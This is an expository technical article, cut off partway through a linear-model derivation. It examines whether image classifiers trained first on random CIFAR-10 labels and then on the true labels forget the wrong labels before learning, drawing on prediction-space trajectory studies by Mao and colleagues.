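# Path dependence in two-stage training: whether networks forget early wrong labels before learning the correct task

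## The two-stage experiment and how its outcome is measured

Two-stage training means training a neural network on one task or set of labels, then training the same network further on another. Developers routinely do this to adapt a network trained on a broad task to a narrow one. Researchers also use it to test how much the first stage still affects the network after the second. In the most extreme version of this experiment, the first set of labels is useless.

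The experiment uses 50,000 small colour photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a dog, a ship or a truck. The experimenter assigns each photograph a random label and trains a network until it reproduces those labels. About one label in ten is right by chance, but no rule connects the labels to the pictures, so the network can only memorise them. The experimenter then replaces the random labels with the true ones and continues training the same network until it fits these as well.

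In the second stage, the network might first unlearn the wrong labels, returning to a state in which it favours no label over any other, and only then learn the true ones. It might instead replace wrong answers with right ones directly. Either way, it might permanently keep something from the first stage. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment. The networks joined the usual course of training at various points without first returning all the way to the state that favours no label, but they ended with a higher test error than networks that had never been trained on the wrong labels.

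### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and returns a probability for each class the input could belong to. With ten classes, it returns ten numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the predicted label. Inside a neural network, the photograph passes through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. The layers between the input and the final probabilities are called hidden layers. The arithmetic depends on the weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. The networks that Mao and colleagues trained on these photographs had between 0.3 million and 44 million weights.

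The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training adjusts the weights to fit only the training images, so the test error, which is the share of test images the network gets wrong, measures how well its learning carries over to new pictures.

Training a classifier usually means minimizing the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln *p* over all training images, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the image's label in the training data. The loss for an image is 0 when *p* is 1, 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, and 6.91 when *p* is 0.001. The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so the same procedure works for random labels.

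At each step of gradient descent, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In practice it estimates these changes from a small random batch of images, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With batches of 200, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 250 steps, and most of the networks in the Mao study trained for 200 epochs.

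Practitioners usually add momentum, weight decay and data augmentation to this recipe. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier steps to each new one. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights and so shrinks them during training. Data augmentation randomly alters the training images each time they are used, for instance by shifting the frame a few pixels or flipping the picture left to right. Mao and colleagues used plain SGD, which leaves out all three, for their two-stage runs. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019), training on random labels first lowered test accuracy by up to 40% with plain SGD, but by almost nothing with all three additions.

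The experiment depends on a network being able to memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that several common image networks do this easily, with no change to the training settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception network, reached 100% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images but 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. The same network trained on true labels scored 85.75% on the test images.

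*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes this to imply that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, because training can reach an enormous range of input-output rules. Such a network has many weight settings that fit the true labels perfectly, and some of them do badly on new images. Something other than a perfect fit must therefore determine which setting training finds, and the starting weights are an obvious candidate.

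### Path dependence and forgetting

Path dependence is how much the final model depends on how training proceeded, not only on the final data and objective. Suppose two networks train on the same true labels with the same loss for the same number of steps, but only one memorised wrong labels beforehand. Any lasting difference between them, beyond the difference expected between two ordinary runs, is path dependence.

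An Alignment Forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defines path dependence in much the same way, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. It lists several properties this covers: repeated runs may differ, small changes in the set-up may matter, early interventions may have large effects, and structures that form early may survive to the end of training. The post groups these properties on the guess that they are correlated, and states that this is unproven. Two-stage training with random labels mostly tests the effect of early interventions, and it uses an extreme one, so a large effect would not show that ordinary training is sensitive to small changes.

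Several things could carry the influence of the first stage into the second. The survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) distinguishes, among other things, the internal state of the optimiser, the order of the data and the path through the weights. Momentum is optimiser state, and it fades fast. By the survey's half-life formula, ln 0.5 / ln β, a momentum coefficient β of 0.9 halves the influence of an old step in fewer than seven new ones. Plain SGD keeps no such state. The networks in the Mao experiment did contain batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the signals inside the network, but at the start of training those averages settle within five to ten steps. So if an effect of the first stage remains after many epochs of plain SGD on the true labels, the weights carried it.

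Forgetting is harder to define. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define it as a loss of predictive information, and note that some researchers equate it with drift in the weights and others with falling performance on an earlier task. They also insist that a definition must not count a justified change of belief as forgetting. This especially matters here because probabilities add up to 1, so a network cannot become sure that a picture shows a dog while staying sure that it shows a ship. A random label is right one time in ten, so a network that fits the true labels must drop from 100% to about 10% agreement with the random ones. This drop shows that the second stage worked, but not whether the network at some point lost everything it had learned in the first stage, or what it kept.

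A more useful standard compares the network with one that never had the first stage. The network has forgotten the wrong labels to the extent that it is indistinguishable from that one. "Forgetting before learning" then means that the effects of the wrong labels disappear before the network learns the true ones. This doesn't determine which model training ends with. The network's predictions could pass through a blank state and the final model could still differ from one trained without the first stage. The network could also reach the same final model without passing through a blank state.

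The comparison also requires an estimate of how much ordinary runs vary. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) set in advance how close the behavior of two language models must be to count as equivalent, but this margin turned out to be smaller than the gap between models with the same history and different random seeds. Even a model with no earlier training to forget would therefore have failed the test.

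### Three places where a trace can remain

The most direct way to tell whether a network forgets its early wrong labels before learning the correct ones is to track its predictions on the training examples, because those are the pictures whose labels changed. Suppose the first stage labelled a photograph of a dog "ship". If the network forgets first, the probability of "ship" falls and spreads out until each of the ten classes has about 0.1, and the probability of "dog" rises only afterwards. If the network exchanges the labels directly, "dog" gains the probability that "ship" loses, and the other eight classes stay near zero throughout. Counting correct answers can miss this difference. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) defines a forgetting event as an example that the network classifies correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. This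 definition registers only a change in the top-ranked class, so a wrong label that has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45 and now ranks second would look the same as one that has vanished.

Predictions on new examples need a separate check. The test images were never given random labels, so the network has no memorised answers for them to forget. Any trace of the early labels would appear as mistakes that an ordinary network does not make. If the retrained network had forgotten those labels, it would give the same answer as an ordinary network on each image. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence, because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights. The networks in each pair learned two earlier tasks in opposite orders, then went through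 exactly the same final training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in test accuracy, but they still disagreed on about 3% of the images.

The strictest test of forgetting is whether a trace of the wrong labels remains in the weights and hidden layers. Any trace in the predictions must come from the weights, which can also hold traces that don't affect the predictions. By this standard, a retrained network has forgotten the wrong labels if it differs internally from an ordinary network by no more than two ordinary networks differ from each other. Comparing weights directly is a poor test of this, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes. Researchers therefore often compare the activity of the hidden layers. When Mutlu did so, the paired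 networks still differed after 50,000 steps of identical training, with no sign that the gap was shrinking towards zero.

A linear probe is a narrower test of how well a given piece of information can be read from one hidden layer. The researcher freezes the network and trains a simple linear classifier on that layer's output. Mutlu's probes, given 500 labelled examples per class, performed almost equally well on both networks of a pair. The layers held much the same usable information about the digits despite their different geometry, so a difference inside a network is not necessarily a handicap.

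Relearning speed is another way to measure whether a network has forgotten its early training. Zhou taught a small language model invented facts, trained it on other facts until it had partly forgotten the first ones, and then taught it the first ones again. The model relearned them faster than it learned matched facts whose names and possible answers it had seen but never learned to connect. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. Because the model had only partly forgotten the old facts, some of the head start was already visible in its answers, but the advantage remained after adjusting for this. The same test could be used for wrong labels by retraining the network on the old random labels after the second stage and comparing how many steps it needs to fit them with how many a network seeing them for the first time needs.

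Such tests matter because a model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the knowledge behind it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on new facts. Its recall of one set of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although those facts never reappeared in the training data, so the weights must have held them all along.

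Early training can also leave a trace that comes from the pictures rather than the wrong labels. Random labels carry no information about what the pictures show, but the pictures have structure, and the network processes each one hundreds of times over a long training run. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that training on random labels aligns the principal components of the weights, their main directions of variation, with those of the data. In some settings this helps a network learn a later task. A network could in principle lose every memorised label and still keep this alignment.

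### Prediction space and the Bhattacharyya distance

The ordinary loss curve cannot show whether a network goes blank, giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, before it learns the true labels. A network that has memorised random labels gives the true label a tiny probability on about nine images in ten, so its loss on the true labels starts high, perhaps around 6, and falls close to 0 by the end. A blank network has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, and the curve has to cross that value whether or not the network goes blank. Accuracy does not help either, because a network that has memorised random labels and a blank one both score about 10% on the true labels. Telling the routes apart requires the full set of predicted probabilities.

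Mao and colleagues describe a network by the probabilities it gives to each of *C* possible classes for every image in a fixed set of *N* images. The complete list of probabilities is a single point in what they call prediction space. Because the probabilities for each image add up to 1, the space has *N*(*C* − 1) dimensions, which comes to 450,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set and 90,000 for the test set. This description doesn't include the weights, so networks of any size and design can be represented in the same space, and a network traces a path through it during training.

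The two reference points are ignorance, where the network gives every class equal probability on every image, and truth, where it gives the correct label probability 1 on every image. Networks with standard random weights normally start near ignorance, so it is a sensible meaning for "blank state", but only in terms of predictions. Many different weight settings produce the same predictions, so a network that returned to ignorance after memorising 50,000 labels would not necessarily have weights close to its original ones.

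To say how far apart two models *u* and *v* are, Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

$$d_B(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

Here $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that model *u* gives to class *c* on image *n*. For each image, the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, takes the square root of each product and adds the results. This sum measures overlap and is 1 if the two predictions are identical and 0 if no class gets positive probability from both models. Taking the negative logarithm gives a distance of 0 for identical predictions and an infinite distance for predictions with no overlap.

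The formula simplifies when one of the models is truth. Truth gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others, so only one term of the inner sum is nonzero. An image whose correct class gets probability *p* from the other model then contributes −½ ln *p*, which is half its cross-entropy loss. For example, an image whose correct class gets 0.6 contributes about 0.26. With ten classes, ignorance gives the correct class probability 1/10, so every image contributes ½ ln 10 and ignorance lies about 1.15 from truth.

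For the dog that the first stage called a ship, the numbers come out like this:

| Probabilities for the photograph | Distance from ignorance | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ship 0.991, every other class 0.001 | 0.90 | 3.45 |
| Every class 0.1 (ignorance) | 0 | 1.15 |
| Ship 0.496, dog 0.496, every other class 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Dog 0.6, the other 0.4 spread evenly | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Dog 1 (truth) | 1.15 | 0 |

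After the network memorises the wrong label, its prediction is three times as far from the truth as a uniform prediction, which gives every class the same probability. More importantly, the distance from the uniform prediction distinguishes the two routes to the correct label. If the network unlearns the wrong label first, this distance drops to about 0 before the prediction moves towards the truth. If probability moves directly from "ship" to "dog" while the other eight classes stay at 0.001, the distance never falls below 0.64.

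The logarithm keeps differences between models visible when the distance is computed over many images. Some other measures, such as the Hellinger distance, multiply the overlaps of all the images together. Even if two models overlap by 0.99 on every one of 50,000 images, the product is around 10 to the power of −218, so nearly every pair of models ends up at the maximum distance. The logarithm avoids this by turning the product into an average. For a rough sense of scale, Mao and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random starting weights typically lie about 0.05 from their common average at the same stage of training.

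However, the Bhattacharyya distance is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. A model certain of "ship" and a model certain of "dog" are each 1.15 from a uniform prediction over the classes, but infinitely far from each other. The sum of the distances along a path through prediction space therefore doesn't mean much.

Averaging over images also hides differences between them. A network at an average distance of 0.32 from ignorance could be moderately uncertain about every photograph, or it could be completely uncertain about half of them and evenly split between the old and new labels on the other half. Distinguishing these cases requires results for individual images.

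## Tracking predictions from random labels to true labels

Telling whether a retrained network returns to the usual course of training requires knowing what that course looks like and how much it varies between networks. Most of the work by Mao and colleagues, which took about 60,000 GPU hours, went into establishing this. The experiment with random labels is a small addition.

### The ordinary course of training

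Mao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, each a combination of architecture (the design of the network), training method and random starting weights. One of the six architectures was fully connected, so every unit in a layer received input from every unit in the layer before. Four were convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture: a plain network (AllCNN), a small and a large residual network, and ConvMixer. The sixth was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns which patches to combine.

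The training methods differed in optimiser, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation, and Mao and colleagues trained each combination from ten sets of starting weights. They excluded runs that failed numerically, so their data contain fewer vision transformers and large residual networks than other networks. They recorded each network's predictions at about 70 moments in training, more often near the start, when predictions change fastest. This gave 151,407 models, counting each network at each recorded moment as a separate model.

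Almost all the networks learned to fit the training images. The median training error was 1.5% or less for every architecture. The median test error ranged from 9.6% for the large residual network to 39.7% for the fully connected one. It was 15.4% for AllCNN, the architecture used later for the two-stage runs.

### Measuring progress

Two networks can follow the same path through prediction space at different speeds, so comparing them epoch by epoch would make their paths look different. Mao and colleagues therefore replaced training time with a measure of how far a model's predictions have moved from ignorance towards truth.

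The measure starts from the square roots of a model's probabilities. For a single image, the ten probabilities add up to 1, so the squares of their square roots do too, and the list of square roots is a point on a sphere of radius 1. The difference between models *u* and *v* on image *n* is then an angle:

$$\theta_n(u,v) = \arccos \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

The sum is the same overlap that appears in the Bhattacharyya distance. The angle is 0 degrees for identical predictions and 90 degrees for predictions with no overlap, such as when one model assigns all its probability to "ship" and the other to "dog". The Bhattacharyya distance is infinite in that case.

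The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, like the route of a long-haul flight. Mathematicians call such a path a geodesic. The geodesic from ignorance to truth follows one of these arcs on every image at once. At a fraction α of the way along, the probability of class *c* on image *n* satisfies

$$\sqrt{p_\alpha^n(c)} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0^n(c)} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_*^n(c)}$$

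where $p_0$ is ignorance, $p_*$ is truth and θ is the angle between them, which is about 71.6 degrees with ten classes. A quarter of the way along, the correct class has a probability of 0.35. Halfway along it has 0.66, and each of the other nine has 0.038.

The progress of a model *w* is the position of the point on this path that lies closest to it, measured by the average angle over all images:

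$$s_w = \arg\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \theta_n(w,\alpha)$$

Mao and colleagues could then compare two whole trajectories by averaging the Bhattacharyya distance between them at equal values of progress.

None of the networks followed the shortest path. Along it, every image improves at the same rate, so the correct class leads on all 50,000 images from the first step and the training error is zero throughout. The networks instead got some images right long before others. Their trajectories stayed close to the shortest path at the beginning and end but moved away from it in between. AllCNN's trajectories deviated the least.

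Models with higher progress are usually more accurate. Across the recorded models, progress accounted for 95% of the variation in training error and 88% of the variation in test error. But a network that is confidently wrong can have high progress and low accuracy. Mao and colleagues show that a network completely certain about every image has a progress of 1 as long as it is wrong on fewer than 68% of them.

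The important case for the two-stage experiment is a network that has perfectly memorised 50,000 random labels. It is certain about every image and correct on a tenth of them. Under this definition, its progress is exactly 0, because the closest point on the path is ignorance. It therefore has the same progress as a network that has learned nothing, and only their distance from ignorance distinguishes them.

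### A map of the recorded models

The trajectories could have varied in 450,000 dimensions. To see how much of that space they occupied, Mao and colleagues used intensive principal component analysis (InPCA). InPCA uses the distance between every pair of models to give each model a list of coordinates from which those distances can be recovered. It then ranks the coordinates by how much of the distances they account for, and the top two or three serve as the axes of a map.

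Under Bhattacharyya distances, a detour can be shorter than the direct route, so an ordinary map cannot reproduce them. InPCA solves this by letting some coordinates subtract from the separation between two points, much as time does in special relativity. With all its coordinates, it reproduces every distance exactly. But the map can be misleading. On the map of the CIFAR-10 models, truth appears more than 4 units away from well-trained networks whose actual distance from it is under 0.2, so the study's numerical comparisons use the full distances instead of positions on the map.

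The top three coordinates preserved 76% of the distance structure for the training images, and the top 50 preserved 98%. These shares, called the explained stress, were 63% and 95% for the test images. The networks had all moved through the same thin region of prediction space, the training manifold, despite their different designs and training methods.

Networks that left this region could return to it. About 1,500 of the recorded models had an error of 90%, the same as guessing, but their predictions were far from uniform and they lay well away from the rest. These models came from 370 runs, more than half of which later reached zero training error.

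The trajectories differed mainly by architecture. When Mao and colleagues grouped them by similarity, the groups mostly matched the architectures, separating the convolutional networks from the fully connected networks and vision transformers. The optimiser and batch size had the next largest effect, while weight decay and data augmentation made only a marginal difference on the training images. The large residual network followed much the same trajectory as the small one but got further along it in the same number of steps.

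Different starting weights made very little difference. Their trajectories were typically 0.05 from the common average, while trajectories from different configurations could be about 0.15 apart. This suggests that ordinary training depends only weakly on its random start, at least for predictions on the training images.

It is less clear why the region is so thin. Mao and colleagues could build a good map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and the average predictions of models at a progress of about 0.2 and about 0.8. After they removed models far from truth, this map preserved distances about as well as the first eight coordinates of the full one. They suggest that all the networks may learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last. They also suspected that the starting point contributes, since standard random weights put nearly every network close to ignorance. They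 could test this by starting networks elsewhere.

### Starting from memorised labels

Mao and colleagues made three random labelings of the CIFAR-10 training set and ran the two-stage experiment with each. For this they used only AllCNN with plain SGD, with ten weight initialisations per labeling. AllCNN is small by current standards, with five convolutional layers and about 0.4 million weights.

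Training on random labels also kept the networks in a thin region of prediction space, so the thinness does not depend on the labels containing anything to learn. When Mao and colleagues mapped the two-stage runs, the top three coordinates explained more than 87% of the stress.

At the start of the second stage, a network is almost as far from ignorance as it can be. A network that had perfectly memorised the random labels would be 1.15 from ignorance, the same distance as truth. A useful benchmark is how close a network would come to ignorance if it took the shortest path from there to truth.

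The shortest path treats two groups of images differently. About one image in ten happened to receive its true label in the first stage. Its prediction is already correct and stays fixed, at a distance of ½ ln 10, or 1.15, from ignorance. For each of the others, such as the dog labelled "ship", the path moves probability from the old label to the new one and gives nothing to the other eight classes. The prediction is nearest to ignorance when "ship" and "dog" have 0.5 each. The overlap with ignorance at that moment is

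$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{10}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}}$$

so the distance is ½ ln 5, or 0.80. All the mislabelled images reach their midpoint together, and the average over the whole training set at that moment is

$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{\ln 10}{2} + \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{\ln 5}{2} \approx 0.115 + 0.724 = 0.839$$

Mao and colleagues give this distance as about 0.83, and the shortest path from the random labels to the true ones never comes closer to ignorance than this.

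The actual networks came much closer to ignorance, with a smallest distance of 0.1 to 0.5 depending on the starting weights. Most of them also came within 0.15 of the trajectories of models that had started from standard random weights. They did so early, by a progress of 0.27 ± 0.15, typically within 3 epochs.

### Whether the networks forgot first

Mao and colleagues conclude that the networks "don't just forget the wrong labels before learning the correct ones". Instead, the trajectories rejoin the ordinary one "at a variety of points" and then follow it to the truth. In the caption to the map of these runs, they write that this happens "quite close to ignorance". Both remarks fit the numbers, although they seem to conflict. The trajectories' closest approach to ignorance is 0.1 to 0.5, which is near compared with a starting distance of about 1.15 or a shortest path that stays 0.84 away,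 but is not 0.

How much forgetting a distance of 0.1 or 0.5 represents is easier to judge from a single image. Suppose the network has reached the moment when it considers "ship" and "dog" equally likely:

| "Ship" and "dog", each | Each of the other eight classes | Distance from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.482 | 0.0045 | 0.50 |
| 0.31 | 0.0475 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

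A network at a distance of 0.5 could therefore be moving almost directly from the old labels to the new ones, because a trace of probability on the other classes is enough to reduce the distance from 0.80 to 0.50. At 0.1, its predictions would be much less certain, but it would still assign the old label more than six times the probability of an unrelated one.

Gradient descent tends to produce such traces even when it unlearns nothing first. Imagine that training could adjust each image's ten scores without affecting any other image, and that the network began with a probability of 0.991 on "ship" and 0.001 on each other class. The cross-entropy loss would push the score for "ship" down and the score for "dog" up at nearly the same rate and leave the others almost alone. When the two scores crossed, "ship" and "dog" would each have a probability of about 0.44 and the other eight classes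 about 0.014 each, which is 0.33 from ignorance. A real network shares its weights among all the images, so this is only a rough guide, and a network that was more certain at the start would stay further away. But it means that coming closer to ignorance than 0.84 is not in itself a sign of forgetting, because training would not follow the shortest path even if the network swapped each label straight for another.

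The average could also come from a network that is blank on some images and completely certain about the rest. A distance of 0.1 would then correspond to certainty on about 9% of the images, and 0.5 to certainty on about 43%. At 0.1, the network would have forgotten nearly everything before relearning it. Mao and colleagues report averages over the training set for these runs, which do not show whether certainty was split this way. The averages also do not show how much of the remaining certainty belonged to old labels and how much to new ones. A network could have lost all its wrong answers and already learned enough right ones to be 0.1 from ignorance.

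A network could also have passed somewhat closer to ignorance between two recordings, so the reported distances are upper bounds on its minimum distance. This matters most in the first few epochs, when the networks approached ignorance.

"Near ignorance" is loosely defined. Mao and colleagues describe ordinary trajectories on the test images as beginning near ignorance, with distances of up to 0.6. Batch normalisation can cause large starting distances, because the untrained network's outputs are too extreme until the running averages settle. Standard random weights therefore don't always give uniform predictions. By the 0.6 standard, all the retrained networks passed near ignorance.

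The spread of closest approaches, from 0.1 to 0.5, is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which every network first returns to a blank state and then learns as though for the first time. If all the networks had passed through the same blank state, their closest approaches would have been near 0. The experiment doesn't rule out substantial forgetting, however. At the lower end of the range, a network had lost most of its confidence in the random labels before it joined the ordinary course of training.

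### How closely the trajectories merged

The claim that the trajectories merged depends on the threshold of 0.15. Mao and colleagues' choice is sensible because two ordinary networks with different configurations can be about that far apart, and by this standard the retrained networks did join the training manifold. But the retrained networks had the same architecture and training method as the ordinary AllCNN networks beside them, and networks that differ only in their starting weights are typically 0.05 from their average. A retrained network could therefore be within 0.15 of an ordinary one and still be distinguishable from it.

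The threshold is especially lenient early in training. On the shortest path from ignorance to truth, the point at a progress of 0.27 gives the correct class a probability of about 0.37 and lies only about 0.06 from ignorance. Ordinary networks stay fairly close to this path at first, so both ignorance and a network that had merely become unsure of everything might be within 0.15 of an ordinary network at that stage. The early merging shows that the retrained networks came close to ordinary networks within a few epochs, but not that they agreed with them about which images were easy.

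Late in training the threshold also hardly discriminates, because any network that fits the true labels ends up near truth. Among the ordinary networks with a training error of at most 10%, the final distance from truth was no more than 0.02, so two networks with nothing in common except a good fit would be very close to each other by then. The middle of training is the most informative part of the comparison, because a network has then learned some images and not others and could have learned them in a different order. The retrained networks did follow the ordinary trajectory during this period, even though they had come from a very different part of prediction space.

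In the introduction to the published version, Mao and colleagues write that such trajectories "merge quickly". They had reason to expect this merging to depend on the data. In runs on artificial data, trajectories from different starting corners merged fastest when a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the inputs. In later work on linear networks, they found that the thinness of the manifold depends critically on the structure of the task.

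### Predictions on new images

Mao and colleagues found that, on the test images, the retrained networks again came close to the ordinary ones midway through training, but this time they later left the ordinary trajectory and ended with a higher test error. They also varied more among themselves, both in how they joined the ordinary trajectory and in where they finished.

This is the clearest sign of path dependence in the experiment. Both groups of networks had the same architecture, and both finished by fitting the same images with the same true labels. If the retrained networks had become equivalent to ordinary ones when their trajectories merged, both groups should have ended training at the same point.

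It also shows that training predictions reveal little about the network that made them. Among ordinary networks, progress on the training images and progress on the test images are almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99), and two networks that differ on one set differ in a similar way on the other. The retrained networks broke this pattern, because their predictions followed the ordinary path to the end on the training images but departed from it on the test images.

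Results on the training and test sets can differ so much because the second-stage loss penalises every departure from truth on the training images but does not apply to the test images. All successful networks must therefore agree on the training images, but they can still disagree on the test images. Even ordinary networks could end as far as 0.58 from truth on the test set, compared with at most 0.02 on the training set. A lasting difference in the weights can therefore affect predictions only on new images.

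The retrained network's weights could well have differed from those of an ordinary network throughout the second stage. Many weight settings give the same predictions, so even when the two networks' predictions are close, they may be computing them in different ways. The same training labels can then change the two networks differently. One possible cause of the higher test error is legacy features, which a network learns in the first stage and keeps using even though it could learn better ones. Predictions alone are not enough to tell whether that happened here.

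Besides seeing wrong labels, the retrained networks went through an entire stage of training that the ordinary networks did not. A control group with an equally long first stage on other labels would help separate the effect of memorising random labels from the effect of starting with weights already trained for a long time.

Mao and colleagues show the rise in test error on a map of the predictions but do not quantify it. Its direction agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that test accuracy fell substantially with plain SGD but hardly at all with the usual additions to it. Mao and colleagues' two-stage runs used only plain SGD, one dataset and one small architecture. Since architecture was the main influence on ordinary trajectories, a vision transformer or a fully connected network might join the manifold elsewhere or take longer to do so. The finding that weight decay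 and augmentation barely change an ordinary trajectory does not carry over to the second stage, because an ordinary run starts near ignorance and has no memorised labels for them to remove.

### When the first task has real structure

In practice, the first stage usually teaches a network a real task, even if that task has little to do with the second. Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2023) used the same geometric tools in *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks* to measure how far training on one task moves a network towards another.

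Their main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained residual networks on parts of it, such as the 118 classes of dogs, or a group they call Instruments, which includes vehicles, devices and clothing. A network trained on dogs has no outputs for trucks or trumpets, so they replaced its last layer with one that covers all 1,000 classes. They set the weights for each class by averaging the network's internal responses to images of that class and scaling the result to a standard length. This procedure, known as imprinting, needs no further training, so they could apply it to thousands of recorded models.

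Networks trained only on dogs made 63.38% as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it. Networks trained on a random third of the classes (333) made 92% as much. The random classes worked better because they came from more varied parts of ImageNet. Training on dogs also brought some progress on Instruments, although the two groups look nothing alike.

These percentages measure how useful the network's internal responses are for the new task once they are connected to the right labels. They are not accuracies, and they do not describe what the network would predict without help. In the random-label experiment, Mao and colleagues tracked the network's own outputs throughout, so the 63% for dogs cannot be compared directly with the progress of 0 for memorised random labels. Imprinting might well reveal something useful in the memorising networks too, since they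 had processed the same photographs many times.

The first stage can be useful even without labels. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a method that makes a network respond similarly to two distorted copies of one picture and differently to different pictures. After imprinting, these networks classified 87.36% of the test images correctly, only about 7% worse than a typical network trained on the labels. Their trajectories also ran fairly close to those of ordinary training. When SimCLR training used pictures from only two of the ten classes, the network followed nearly the same course as with all ten up to a progress of about 0.4. A good part of what a network learns about these pictures in ordinary training therefore comes from the pictures rather than the labels.

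Networks trained on different tasks, however, shared only the early part of their trajectories before splitting and ending as different models. The shared part was longer for related tasks than for unrelated ones. Together, the trajectories still occupied a low-dimensional region. For six ImageNet tasks, the top three coordinates explained about 80% of the stress. *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a thesis that covers both lines of work, also reports this low dimensionality for networks first trained on different tasks.

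Ramesh and colleagues also ran a true second stage. They took networks from various points of ordinary CIFAR-10 training and trained all their layers further on only two classes, either airplanes and automobiles or birds and cats. A network that had finished ordinary training barely moved, because it could already tell the two classes apart. Networks taken from early in training moved a long way, and some, including ones trained for only one epoch, lost progress on the full ten-class task. Ramesh and colleagues interpret this loss as unlearning, in which the network gives up part of what it had learned in order to fit the new task.

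This backward movement resembles forgetting before learning, but the situation with random labels is almost the reverse. The two-class task is consistent with the first task and only stops rewarding the network for recognising the other eight classes. The loss of progress shows that the network became less suited to the ten-class task, which could have happened while it was learning the two-class task rather than before. With random labels, the second stage contradicts about nine in ten of the answers the network has memorised, so the network has to replace them whatever path its predictions take.

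Trajectories that split suggest why a long first stage can do harm even when its labels are correct. If two tasks share only the early part of their trajectories, a network trained to the end of the first task has passed the point where it could still follow either one. Ramesh and colleagues therefore argue that starting from a fully trained network can lower accuracy on the second task, and they note that other researchers have observed this in practice. They add that the best stopping point is hard to know in advance because it depends on a trajectory the network has yet to take.

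## What the mathematics of linear models predicts

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For such a model, one can calculate exactly how long memorised wrong labels last in a second training stage and whether they affect the final weights. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) studied linear models because linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 moved through much the same region of prediction space as deep networks. A map built only from the linear networks also represented the deep ones fairly well.

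### How fast wrong labels fade

Suppose there are *n* training examples, each with a list of features $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, such as +1 for a dog and −1 for a ship. The model predicts $\hat{y}_i = w \cdot x_i$, where *w* is its list of weights, and training minimises the average squared error. Let *r*(*t*) be the list of all *n* errors, $\hat{y}_i - y_i$, after *t* steps of gradient descent. The next step changes them according to

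$$r(t+1) = (I - \alpha K)\,r(t)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. *K* is an *n* by *n* table whose entry $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j / n$ measures how similar examples *i* and *j* are. Correcting the error on one photograph also changes the predictions for similar photographs, and *K* gives the size of that change. *K* stays the same throughout training because the inputs don't change.

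Splitting the errors into components along the eigenvectors of *K* simplifies the equation. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training examples that *K* only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Every training step multiplies that component of the error by 1 − αλ. The model therefore quickly learns patterns that many examples share, which have large eigenvalues, and takes much longer to learn patterns that distinguish a few similar examples, which have small ones.

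Now compare two runs on the true labels *y*. An ordinary run starts with every prediction at zero, which is the counterpart of ignorance when the labels are +1 and −1. The other run starts from a model that has memorised wrong labels *y'*. Their initial errors are −*y* and *y'* − *y*, so after *t* steps their predictions differ by

$$(I-\alpha K)^t(y'-y) - (I-\alpha K)^t(-y) = (I-\alpha K)^t\,y'$$

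The true labels cancel, and the gap between the runs is whatever remains of the wrong ones. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the retrained model's prediction is

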